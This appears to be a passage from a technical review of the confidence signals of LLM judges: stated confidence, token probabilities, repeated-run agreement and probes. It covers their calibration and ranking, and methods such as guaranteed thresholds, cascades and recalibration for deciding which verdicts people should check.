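The hope that stated confidence would be well calibrated goes back to *Just Ask for Calibration* (Katherine Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), which found that models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4, often stated confidence levels that were better calibrated than their internal probabilities. One likely reason is that this training makes the internal probabilities less well calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this training, and that instruction tuning and human feedback worsen their calibration even when accuracy improves. The 2023 study had models answer questions, so its finding may not hold when they judge other models' answers.

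*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested the idea on 490 pairs of chatbot responses. The table groups the pairs by the probability the judge gave to response A and shows how often A was better according to the dataset's reference scores.

| Probability of A | Stated: average | Stated: A was better | Token: average | Token: A was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
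| 0 to 0.2 | 0.17 | 12% | 0.03 | 31% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.29 | 41% | 0.31 | 57% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.50 | 38% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 46% | 0.69 | 36% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.88 | 76% | 0.98 | 61% |

The average gap between the probability and the outcome was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. This average counts all five groups equally, whereas ECE weights them by size. Weighting by size would probably increase the average gap for token probabilities, because most of them were below 0.2 or above 0.8, where the gaps were 0.29 and 0.37.

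Landesberg's explanation is that token probabilities show the model's confidence after it has committed to an answer format. When it may output only "A" or "B", it gives its choice a very high probability even if the choice is wrong, whereas a request for a probability makes it consider its uncertainty. The comparison doesn't test this explanation, and training that pushes token probabilities towards 0 and 1 would produce the same result. Writing "0.7" also takes only a few tokens, which leaves little room for deliberation. In another experiment, Landesberg concluded that extra reasoning was not what made a judge's stated uncertainty useful.

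The judge's stated probabilities were informative only at the extremes. When it stated a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, response A was better about half of the time, whatever the exact number.

Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues provide broader evidence from marking student answers. Seven open models with 4 to 120 billion parameters decided whether each answer met a point in the marking rubric, using one dataset of long chemistry answers (RiceChem) and two of short science answers (SciEntsBank and Beetle). Stated confidence had the lowest ECE in all six combinations of dataset and model size group. For the large models, its ECE averaged 0.142, compared with 0.221 for agreement among five runs and 0.242 for token probability. The best single judge, GPT-OSS-120B, averaged 0.100 with stated confidence.

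Repeated runs gave poorly calibrated confidence because the judges nearly always returned the same verdict. All five runs agreed in 89.5% of cases, four in 6.1% and three in 4.5%. Average confidence was therefore about 0.97, while accuracy was about 74%. This difference of 0.23 accounts for nearly all of the method's ECE.

All three options were poor, though stated confidence was the best of them. On SciEntsBank, the large models were right 78.3% of the time. Attaching a confidence of 0.783 to every verdict would have given a Brier score of about 0.783 × 0.217 = 0.17, which is better (lower) than the 0.183 from the judges' stated confidence. On the other two datasets, using the judges' overall accuracy for every verdict would also have beaten their stated confidence.

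### Overconfidence on JudgeBench

The most cited evidence against stated confidence is *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* by Tian, Han and colleagues (2026). They ran 14 models on JudgeBench and asked each to state its confidence from 0 to 100. They also measured agreement among ten runs and, where they could, token probability. The table shows six of the judges, with accuracy figures from the runs with stated confidence.

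| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, ten runs | ECE, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49.7% | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.0% | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

GPT-4.1 was right 63% of the time with an average confidence of roughly 90%. Errors this large make the figures useless as probabilities. But when Tian, Han and colleagues measured all three signals for eight judges, stated confidence had the lowest ECE for six. The study is strong evidence that judges overstate their confidence, but it gives no reason to prefer the other two signals to asking.

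The scoring rule may exaggerate the judges' overconfidence. Mistral-Nemo's accuracy of 20% is far below the 50% expected from guessing between two responses, so a pair probably counted as right only if the judge chose correctly in both orders, which is JudgeBench's usual rule. If so, the researchers compared the judge's confidence in a single verdict with its accuracy across two. A judge that is right 70% of the time in each order could be right in both orders only 50% of the time. Its stated confidence of 70% would then look 20 points too high, even though it matched the judge's accuracy on single verdicts.

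### Probes, and a habit of saying 90%

*Calibrating LLM Judges* compared stated confidence, agreement among ten runs and the probe. The judges reasoned first, then gave a verdict, then a confidence figure. The table shows ECE on two benchmarks not used to train the probe.

| Judge and benchmark | Accuracy | Stated | Ten runs | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, JudgeBench | 54.9% | 0.188 | 0.171 | 0.119 |
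| Llama 70B, JudgeBench | 64.4% | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| Qwen 32B, JudgeBench | 79.7% | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| Llama 8B, RewardBench | 74.3% | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.145 |
| Llama 70B, RewardBench | 89.0% | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B, RewardBench | 93.8% | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

On JudgeBench, the probe's calibration error (ECE) was between a third and a half lower than that of stated confidence. On RewardBench, stated confidence did better than the probe and looked excellent. The researchers attribute this to the easier cases, on which a judge that always states high confidence looks well calibrated. Qwen 32B's results fit this explanation. Its ECE was 0.107 on JudgeBench and 0.027 on RewardBench, close to the 0.10 and 0.04 that a judge would get by writing "90%" after every verdict. A good ECE on an easy benchmark is therefore very weak evidence that a judge's confidence distinguishes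 its correct verdicts from its wrong ones.

The probe errs in the opposite direction, assigning too little confidence to verdicts on easy pairs, because its training cases were harder than RewardBench. A user who mainly wants to avoid trusting wrong verdicts may accept that. But the probe needs access to the judge's activations, so it can't be used with models available only through a provider's interface, and fine-tuning the judge may require a new probe.

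### Scores on a 100-point scale

*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (Wang, Deng and Yang, 2026) provides the clearest case in which token probabilities did better. Its judges scored texts from 0 to 100 on 14 measures, such as politeness, formality and the stance of central bank statements. A score counted as right if it fell within a set distance of the human score, for example 10 points. Each judge also stated the probability that its score was that close.

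Stated confidence had an average ECE between 0.34 and 0.54 for the eight models. For the four open models, the researchers also calculated two kinds of token probability: the geometric mean of the probabilities of the score's tokens, and P(True).

| Judge | Stated | Geometric mean | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.459 | 0.180 | 0.597 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.540 | 0.228 | 0.357 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.425 | 0.207 | 0.693 |
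| Gemma-2-9B | 0.478 | 0.212 | 0.513 |

The geometric mean has by far the lowest ECE, but it estimates how likely the judge was to write exactly "73", while the user wants to know whether 73 is close to what people would say. A judge that splits its probability among 71, 73 and 75 gives each a low probability even if all three are close enough. The judges were often wrong on these tasks, so a method that produces low confidence scores gets a low ECE.

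The Brier scores support this reading. The geometric mean scored between 0.229 and 0.262, while a judge that always answered 50% would score 0.25. Stated confidence scored between 0.35 and 0.51 across the eight models, so a fixed 50% would have been better in every case. P(True), which also uses token probabilities, was worse than stated confidence for three of the four judges.

### Repeated verdicts can repeat a mistake

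Running a judge several times shows how much its verdicts vary, which is different from how far they are from the truth. Suppose that, on a given response, the judge's scores are on average b points too high and vary between runs with variance v. The average of n runs then has an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{v}{n}$$

With b = 2 and v = 1, the expected squared error is 5 for one run and 4.06 for the average of 16 runs. Averaging more runs can't bring it below 4.

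Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) saw this in practice in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* They took model solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors that should lower the grade by a known number of points. Experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. The LLM judges had a correct solution and a marking scheme. The table shows how many points too high the judges' grades were on average.

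| Judge | One verdict | Majority of 16 | Arguing for each grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.69 | −0.62 | −0.60 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.24 | 2.15 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.35 | 1.38 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.73 | 1.81 | −0.98 |

Voting left the bias almost unchanged. Kimi K2.5 was still more than two points too generous after 16 verdicts, so agreement among them would have wrongly suggested that they were accurate.

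For the last column, the judge instead wrote a justification for each possible grade and then repeatedly rated how fair the justified grades were. Asking the original question more often had not helped with the bias, but this procedure removed much of it for three of the four judges. Qwen3.5-27B became too strict.

Ospanov and colleagues ran the judges at a sampling temperature of 0.1, which makes repeated verdicts very similar. A higher temperature would have revealed more uncertainty. *Calibrating LLM Judges* found that agreement between runs was worst calibrated at temperature 0 and best at about 0.7, and that using more than ten runs added little. However, comparing runs can't reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time, whatever the temperature.

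### Calibration is not the same as ranking

A user who wants to find the wrong verdicts needs the judge to be less confident in them than in the right ones. The numbers themselves can be wrong. The usual measure of this ability is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

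An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. Suppose a judge gives 0.95 to seven right verdicts and 0.90 to three wrong ones. Its AUROC is 1, because every right verdict ranks above every wrong one. Its average confidence is 0.935 and its accuracy is 0.7, so with bins 0.1 wide its ECE is 0.235. If it instead gave 0.7 to all ten verdicts, its ECE would be 0 and its AUROC would be 0.5.

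The two measures favour different signals in the student-answer study. The table gives the averages for the large models.

| Dataset | ECE: stated | ECE: five runs | ECE: token | AUROC: stated | AUROC: five runs | AUROC: token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.150 | 0.218 | 0.250 | 0.612 | 0.563 | 0.644 |
| SciEntsBank | 0.121 | 0.198 | 0.215 | 0.639 | 0.550 | 0.657 |
| Beetle | 0.156 | 0.249 | 0.262 | 0.635 | 0.539 | 0.618 |

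Token probability has the worst ECE on all three datasets but gives the best ranking on two of them, since inflated probabilities can still be in roughly the right order. The study's highest AUROC, 0.728, came from the token probabilities of the Qwen3-Next-80B version without long reasoning. This fits the earlier finding that writing an explanation first pushes the verdict's probabilities towards 0 and 1.

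Agreement among five runs ranks verdicts poorly because so many of them tie at 100%. Even if every verdict with a split vote had been wrong, AUROC could have reached only about 0.70.

None of these signals separates right from wrong verdicts well. An AUROC of 0.64 means that when a right verdict is compared with a wrong one, the wrong one has the higher confidence roughly a third of the time.

The probe's advantage also shrinks on this measure. On JudgeBench, the probe nearly halved Llama 70B's calibration error, but its AUROC was 0.581, compared with 0.580 for stated confidence. For Qwen 32B, the figures were 0.712 and 0.692. For GPT-OSS-20B, stated confidence ranked verdicts slightly better than the probe did, at 0.645 against 0.620. The probe mostly corrects how high or low the confidence figures are, and a user with labelled verdicts can do much of that by recalibrating the stated figures.

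Even two measures of ranking can give different results. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three confidence signals for GPT-4.1-mini on 50 hard science questions, which the model was answering, not judging. Agreement among repeated answers had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31 against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). But stated confidence did better when the researchers added answers one by one, most confident first, and averaged the error rate along the way. Its average was 0.30, against 0.44 for agreement. With 50 questions, chance could explain either result. On competition mathematics, the model gave a readable confidence figure for only 3 of 50 problems.

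When a judge's confidence ranks its verdicts poorly, keeping only the confident ones can make a study's results less accurate. In one test, Wang, Deng and Yang had GPT-5-nano score the stance of about 4,000 sentences from US central bank documents, then estimated how that stance related to inflation. The coefficient was 0.086 with human labels, 0.048 with all of the model's scores, and 0.026 with only the scores above 90% confidence.

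### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict between studies arises because they address different questions. Those that favour stated confidence mostly show that it is better calibrated than token probabilities or repeated runs, while those that criticise it mostly show that it is too high. Both can be true of the same judge, as with GPT-4.1 on JudgeBench.

The remaining differences come partly from the judge models. In the student-answer study, larger models' stated confidence was better calibrated than that of smaller models (0.142 against 0.197), but their token probabilities were slightly worse calibrated (0.242 against 0.226). In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, repeated runs made the Llama judges overconfident and the Qwen judges underconfident, so a result for one model family doesn't reliably predict the result for another. Almost all of these judges date from 2025 or earlier.

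Two results for 70B Llama judges on JudgeBench show how much the scoring and the prompt can matter. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.47 in the study by Tian, Han and colleagues and 0.145 in *Calibrating LLM Judges*. If both judges were overconfident throughout, their average confidence was about 89% and 79%, and their accuracy was 42% and 64%. About two-thirds of the difference in ECE would therefore come from accuracy, and so probably from how each study counted a right verdict and which pairs it used. The other third would come from the second judge's lower stated confidence, which may be because its prompt told it to reason first and express any doubts as it did so. *Calibrating LLM Judges* reports that such hedging improves the calibration of the confidence the judge then states.

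Small details of wording can also cause problems. One prompt in that study asks for a confidence from 0 to 100 but gives "Confidence: 0.85" as an example. A judge that copied the example would appear less than 1% confident unless the software corrected for it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list sensitivity to phrasing and the lack of a standard way to ask among the main weaknesses of stated confidence.

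Studies also use "the model's probability" to refer to different measurements. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) points out that one earlier comparison estimated the model's probability of an answer from ten samples, because token probabilities were not available. Other studies use the probability of a single token. A finding that stated confidence beats "the model's probability" may therefore mean that it beats an estimate from repeated sampling.

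ECE and the Brier score can rank confidence signals differently. For the small models on SciEntsBank, stated confidence had the lowest ECE of the three signals (0.208) but the worst Brier score (0.255, compared with 0.227 for token probability). *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that stated confidence values often cluster at a few round numbers, which ECE can miss, and measures their spread separately.

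### Whether the question changes the verdict

Few studies directly test whether asking a judge for a confidence figure changes its verdict. The closest is Landesberg, in which a judge scored four responses to each of 300 prompts. The judge picked the best response 39% of the time, whether or not it was asked for a 95% confidence interval with each score. Telling it to think step by step lowered accuracy to 35%, but that difference of about 12 prompts could be due to chance. The intervals were too narrow, containing the reference score only 74% of the time.

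Other studies offer indirect evidence, because they used a different prompt for each signal with the same judges. In the student-answer study, average accuracy with stated confidence was within 1.3 points of accuracy with token probability in every condition. On JudgeBench, the difference was at most 1.5 points for seven of eight judges and 3.1 points for Mistral-Nemo. Asking for a confidence figure therefore seems to do little harm to accuracy. The verdicts may still differ, since a prompt can correct some mistakes and introduce as many new ones.

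There is even less evidence on whether the judge should state its confidence before or after an explanation. In the JudgeBench prompt used by Tian, Han and colleagues, the judge gives its verdict, then its confidence, then its explanation, so its confidence can't draw on the explanation unless it has reasoned beforehand. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, the judge states its confidence after its reasoning and verdict. The 70B Llama judges stated lower confidence in the second study, but the studies differed in too many other ways to attribute this to the order.

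An explanation could lower the judge's confidence by uncovering a reason for doubt, or raise it by reading like a case for the verdict. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a finding that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. A user could therefore try asking for the confidence figure in a separate call that presents the verdict as someone else's.

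Users can easily test all of this on their own cases. To see whether asking for confidence changes verdicts, they can run the same cases with and without the request, count the verdicts that differ, and subtract the number that differ between two runs of an identical prompt. To test the order, they can keep the verdict and explanation fixed and ask for the confidence figure once before the explanation and once after it. If the figures differ, the better position is the one whose figures more closely match the known outcomes.

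## Using a judge's confidence to decide which verdicts people should check

A user who can afford to have people check some verdicts, but not all of them, wants them to check the ones most likely to be wrong. In selective judging, the user keeps every verdict whose confidence c reaches a threshold λ and passes the rest to a stronger judge or a person. (The routers described earlier choose between reasoning and a direct verdict before the judge starts. Here the choice comes after the verdict.) Two figures describe the result:

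$$\text{coverage} = \Pr(c \ge \lambda) \qquad \text{selective accuracy} = \Pr(v = y \mid c \ge \lambda)$$

where v is the verdict and y is the right answer or the human label. Raising the threshold usually lowers the first and raises the second. Suppose a judge gives 1,000 verdicts, of which 210 are wrong:

| Threshold | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Verdicts passed on | Wrong verdicts among them |
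|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30% | 95% | 700 | 195 |
| 0.8 | 60% | 90% | 400 | 150 |
| 0.7 | 80% | 85% | 200 | 90 |
| None | 100% | 79% | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.8, people check 400 verdicts and see 150 of the 210 errors. If they checked 400 verdicts at random, they would see about 84.

The user doesn't know these accuracies in advance. Most judges are overconfident, so the verdicts kept at a threshold of 0.9 may be right much less than 90% of the time. Choosing a threshold therefore requires some cases with known labels.

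### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) shows how to choose a confidence threshold for pairwise comparisons so that the verdicts above it agree with people at a rate the user sets.

Their confidence signal is called simulated annotators. The user writes N prompts, each containing K pairs with the verdicts that one human annotator gave, and asks the judge to predict that annotator's verdict on a new pair. The confidence is the average probability of the preferred response:

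$$c(x) = \max_y \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p(y \mid x, \text{examples from annotator } j)$$

If the judge gives Response A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5 across five prompts, the verdict is A with a confidence of 0.7, the average. When a dataset had only one label per pair, Jung and colleagues used different example pairs in each prompt instead of different annotators' labels.

With GPT-4 as the judge on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot comparisons, imitating real annotators lowered the ECE from 0.217 for token probability to 0.095 and raised the AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723. With random labels on the examples, the figures were still 0.113 and 0.705. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on imitating real annotators, and may have come from averaging over several prompts.

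The guarantee works with other confidence signals too. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) reports that a trained confidence estimator met the target more often than simulated annotators did.

To choose the threshold, the user starts at a strict value such as 0.999 and lowers it step by step. At each step, the user counts the labelled pairs that the threshold keeps, n, and the verdicts among them that disagree with the human label, w. The observed error rate w/n could be low by luck, so the user calculates an upper bound on the true rate:

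$$\hat{R}^{+}(\lambda) = \sup\{R : \Pr(\mathrm{Bin}(n, R) \le w) \ge \delta\}$$

This is the highest true error rate at which w or fewer errors in n verdicts would still have a probability of at least δ. The search stops when the bound exceeds the user's limit α, and the user takes the last threshold that passed. With α and δ both at 0.1, these are the most errors a threshold can have and still pass:

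| Labelled verdicts kept | Most errors allowed | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0 | 0% |
| 50 | 1 | 2% |
| 100 | 5 | 5% |
| 200 | 14 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 87 | 8.7% |

A threshold that keeps fewer than 22 verdicts fails even if all of them are correct, so the first threshold has to keep at least 22 or the search ends immediately.

The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of labelled pairs,

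$$\Pr(v = y \mid c \ge \lambda) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

In the example, at least 90% of users who followed the procedure with their own random sample would get a threshold at which the kept verdicts agree with people at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the judge is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, though fewer of its verdicts would then be kept.

### Passing uncertain cases to a stronger judge

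The same procedure works for a cascade, where a cheap judge goes first and a stronger one judges only the cases on which the first is unsure. The user sets the first judge's threshold on all the labelled pairs, and the second judge's on the pairs the first left undecided. With three judges, each test uses δ/3. The chance that any threshold lets the error rate exceed the limit is then at most δ, and the cascade's error rate can't exceed the highest error rate of any judge on the cases it decides. Cases on which the last judge is unsure get no verdict.

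Jung and colleagues ran Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in that order, with about 500 labelled pairs. The targets were 90% agreement on summaries (TL;DR) and 85% on chatbot responses (ChatArena). They repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data. "Target met" is the percentage of splits in which the kept verdicts reached the target.

| Method | TL;DR: coverage | TL;DR: target met | ChatArena: coverage | ChatArena: target met |
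|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, all verdicts | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-4, threshold equal to the target | 89.6 | 42.0 | 95.2 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4, threshold that just met the target on labelled pairs | 57.7 | 47.5 | 60.9 | 54.4 |
| Cascade with the guarantee | 55.7 | 90.8 | 63.2 | 91.0 |

Taking the judge's confidence at face value almost never met the target on ChatArena. Choosing the threshold that just met the target on the labelled pairs succeeded about half of the time, as expected without a margin for chance. The cascade met the target in about 91% of splits, close to the 90% that the theorem guarantees. GPT-4 gave only 17.5% of the cascade's verdicts on ChatArena.

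Whether the cascade saves money depends on the confidence signal. With five simulated annotators, the ChatArena cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With one simulated annotator, it cost 0.66 times as much, kept 60.9% of verdicts and still met the target in 90.3% of splits.

These models are long outdated, but newer results support the same conclusion. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compares a cheap judge that returns only label probabilities with other judges, including GPT-6. When the cheap judge's confident verdicts were accepted and the rest went to a reasoning judge, the combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone on 1,610 pairs and cost 41% as much. The accuracy gain is a net difference of only about 14 verdicts, so the saving is the more important result. Confidence was a less reliable sign of a correct verdict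 on pairs designed to mislead through style and on prose without a reference answer.

### What the guarantee assumes

The labelled cases must be a random sample of the kind of case the judge will see later. Jung and colleagues tested a mismatch by setting thresholds on responses from some models and applying them to responses from others. The cascade still met an 85% target in 91% of splits, although coverage fell to 55%. Both sets of responses answered questions from the same source, so this doesn't show that a threshold set on chat would work for code.

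The guarantee also covers the kept verdicts only as a group. If mathematics is a small part of the sample, a judge can agree with people on 90% of the kept verdicts overall but only 70% of those about mathematics. A user who cares about one category needs enough labels from that category to test it separately.

Jung and colleagues also assume that errors tend to become more common as the threshold falls. If they don't, the search may stop early and keep few verdicts, but the guarantee still holds. The search can end at a threshold where the error rate exceeds the limit only if it first accepts the strictest such threshold, and the chance of that is at most δ.

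The assumption that agreement rises with confidence fails when the judge has to pick the best of many responses. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the judge's agreement with people at 20 confidence thresholds and counted how often a stricter threshold had lower agreement than a looser one. For Qwen2.5-72B on summaries, this happened in 14% of comparisons with five candidates and 34% with twenty. A rate of 50% would mean that confidence was useless. Their remedy is to make a shortlist that probably contains the human favourite, then choose from it only if the judge is confident. This cut the rate to 4% or less at each stage.

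A threshold can't remove errors that the judge makes with high confidence. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes a panel of judges that gave firm verdicts, such as "refutes", on claims where the evidence didn't justify a firm verdict either way. Its average confidence was 0.90 in 28 such errors and 0.93 in its correct firm verdicts, so no threshold removed the errors without also removing many correct verdicts. The panel's ECE on claims with a clear answer was only 0.07.

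On ChatArena, an average of 82% of human raters chose the majority response on the pairs passed on to a person, compared with 90% on the pairs where the judge's verdict was kept. One more opinion therefore won't settle some of the pairs that reach a person, because people disagree about them. Computing a model's win rate from the kept verdicts alone would also leave out many of the closest comparisons.

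### Keeping more verdicts

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, use a less demanding test. Their threshold passes if

$$w - \alpha n \le -1$$

With a limit of 10% and 200 kept verdicts, this allows 19 errors instead of 14. But the guarantee holds only on average over all the labelled samples a user might have drawn, so an individual user's error rate can exceed the limit. With 1,000 labelled pairs and a 10% limit, coverage on MT-Bench ranged from 25% for Qwen2.5-7B to 54% for Llama-3.1-70B. On RewardBench, where the judges were more accurate, it ranged from 59% to 98%.

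The user can also give the judge more information before passing a case to a person. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), judges decided whether answers to factual questions were correct. When a judge was unsure, the software searched the web, added the results to the prompt and applied a second threshold to the new verdict. With a 20% error limit, this raised the share of verdicts Qwen3-8B kept on one question set from 7% to 82%. With a 5% limit, none of the four judges kept more than about a fifth of its verdicts on any set. The formal guarantee holds for a fixed pair of thresholds. The main results use the best of many pairs, so a user who needs the guarantee has to apply the stricter correction in the paper.

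### Fitting confidence to observed accuracy

Recalibration changes the confidence figures themselves. The user fits a map from raw confidence to observed accuracy on labelled cases, then applies it to new verdicts. Two common maps are temperature scaling and Platt scaling:

$$g_T(s) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(s)}{T}\right) \qquad\qquad g_{a,b}(s) = \sigma(a\,\operatorname{logit}(s) + b)$$

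where s is the raw confidence, logit(s) = ln(s/(1 − s)), and σ is its inverse. If a judge is right 75% of the time when it reports 0.9, temperature scaling with T = 2 corrects this exactly. The same map turns 0.8 into 0.67 and 0.99 into 0.91.

Recalibrating with a map that always rises with the confidence s keeps the verdicts in the same order, so a user who checks the 400 least confident verdicts will check the same 400 either way. Recalibration matters when the user decides what to check by comparing the confidence with a threshold. Suppose a check costs 1 pound and an undetected error costs 5. A check is then worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 20%, so the user should check verdicts whose chance of being correct is below 0.8. If the judge reports 0.9 when that chance is 0.75, the user will skip checks that are worth making.

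Corrected probabilities also help when the user wants to rank models. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, had eight judges score pairs of chatbot responses on six criteria, in both orders. They took the average score gap s and converted it into the probability that people would prefer the first response:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta s}}$$

Each judge has one parameter, β, fitted to human votes. With β = 0.5, a gap of 1 point gives a probability of 0.62 and a gap of 6 gives 0.95. When both the judge and the human voter picked a winner, they agreed 53% of the time at the smallest gaps and 85% at gaps above 4. After fitting, seven of the eight judges had an ECE of 0.06 or less, while Qwen3.5-27B had 0.10 and remained overconfident. These figures exclude ties, which were about 40% of the human votes.

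Kargi and Salinas then used the probabilities to estimate Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses so that the gap between two models' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Counting every verdict as a full win, loss or tie gave an average error of 45.9 points against ratings from human votes. Using the probabilities reduced the error to 17.9 points and barely changed the ranking. Most of this improvement seems to come from not treating verdicts as certain. When the researchers counted every win as 75%, whatever the score gap, the average error was 17.5 points, but they chose that figure of 75% after seeing the human ratings.

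They also used conformal prediction to give each new model a margin of error. This method sets the interval's width from the errors on models whose human ratings are already known. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge, using probabilities narrowed the typical 90% interval from 261 points to 78.

### Whether a map carries over to another task

In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested maps fitted on one task and used on another. Their 13 judges stated the probability that an answer was correct in eight domains, including mathematics, code and summaries. Across two sets of answers, this gave 1,176 transfers from one domain to another. The table covers the 448 in the main experiment. A negative change in the Brier score means the map improved on raw confidence.

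| Map | Labels from | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt | One other domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature | One other domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature | All seven other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt | The new domain, 16 cases | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature | The new domain, 16 cases | −0.171 | 9% |

Calibrating with sixteen labels from the new domain worked better than using a calibration map from another domain. But the average Brier score for raw confidence was 0.414, and the best method only lowered it to about 0.243, barely better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from moving overconfident figures towards 50%.

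The judges in the table are small models. Four stronger models started with better raw confidence, and a Platt map from another domain made it worse in 55% of transfers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same pattern. Maps from other domains made its confidence worse on average, while 16 local labels improved it. Each test used only 24 cases, so the averages are more reliable than any single transfer.

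Afrin and Shihab also looked for ways to predict when a map would fail. The difference in accuracy between two domains correlated only weakly with failure (0.25 on one set of answers and 0.09 on the other). A formal test detected 13% of bad maps with 1,024 labels per domain, and those labels would be better used to fit a new map.

Kargi and Salinas had more success with transfer. Using β from one set of chatbot comparisons on a newer set raised the average rating error from 23.0 to 23.9 points, and using it on French conversations raised it from 32.0 to 32.3. They fitted a single number to thousands of votes and applied it to the same kind of task, whereas Afrin and Shihab fitted their maps to 24 cases and applied them across tasks as different as arithmetic and summarising. Kargi and Salinas also left the Qwen judges, whose score gaps were only weakly related to human preferences in French,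 out of the transfer test. Even for the other judges, the margins of error transferred badly. Intervals meant to contain the human rating 90% of the time did so 71% of the time on the newer set and 82% on the French one.

A user who recalibrates a judge's confidence also has to reset any fixed threshold. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, a Platt map fitted on other domains moved many confidence figures below a threshold of 0.5. Coverage, the share of cases not deferred, fell from 74% to 37%, and the combined penalty for errors and deferrals rose from 0.507 to 0.728 per case.

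### Deferring when repeated grades disagree

A user without access to token probabilities can run the judge several times on each case and have people check the cases where its verdicts differ. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-72B grade each short science answer ten times. They accepted a grade only if enough of the runs agreed, and left the other answers to people. The table compares the loosest rule, 55% agreement, with the strictest, 95%.

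| Grading scheme | Coverage, loosest | Accuracy, loosest | Coverage, strictest | Accuracy, strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or incorrect | 98.2% | 77.4% | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Five categories | 92.8% | 59.3% | 54.0% | 64.1% |

In the two-way scheme, the stricter rule defers another 12.6 answers per 100. By these figures, the judge had graded about 6.6 of them correctly, which is close to guessing, so disagreement between runs picks out cases the judge can't decide. But the stricter rule still leaves about 16 wrong grades per 100 answers, compared with 22 under the loose rule, because the judge repeats most of its mistakes in nearly every run. People would have to grade one answer in seven to remove about a quarter of the errors, and the user would pay for ten runs of every answer.

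### How many labels a user needs

The number depends on what the user wants from them. Sixteen labelled cases from the task at hand were enough to improve badly overconfident figures in Afrin and Shihab's tests. A threshold with a guarantee takes hundreds. Even if the judge makes no errors on the labelled verdicts it keeps, their number n has to satisfy

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1 - \alpha)}$$

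With δ = 0.1, an error limit of 10% requires at least 22 kept verdicts, a limit of 5% requires 45 and a limit of 1% requires 230, assuming none of them is wrong. If the threshold keeps 30% of cases, getting 230 kept verdicts takes about 770 labels. Real judges make some errors, which raises the number of labels needed, so the 500 that Jung and colleagues used are a reasonable starting point for limits of 10 to 15%. People should also check a few randomly chosen kept verdicts from time to time, because the guarantee no longer holds if the cases change.

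A user with enough labels to set a threshold can work with a badly calibrated judge, because the threshold depends only on how the judge's confidence ranks its verdicts. The overconfident judge in the earlier example gave 0.95 to its right verdicts and 0.90 to its wrong ones, so a threshold between the two would keep only the right ones.

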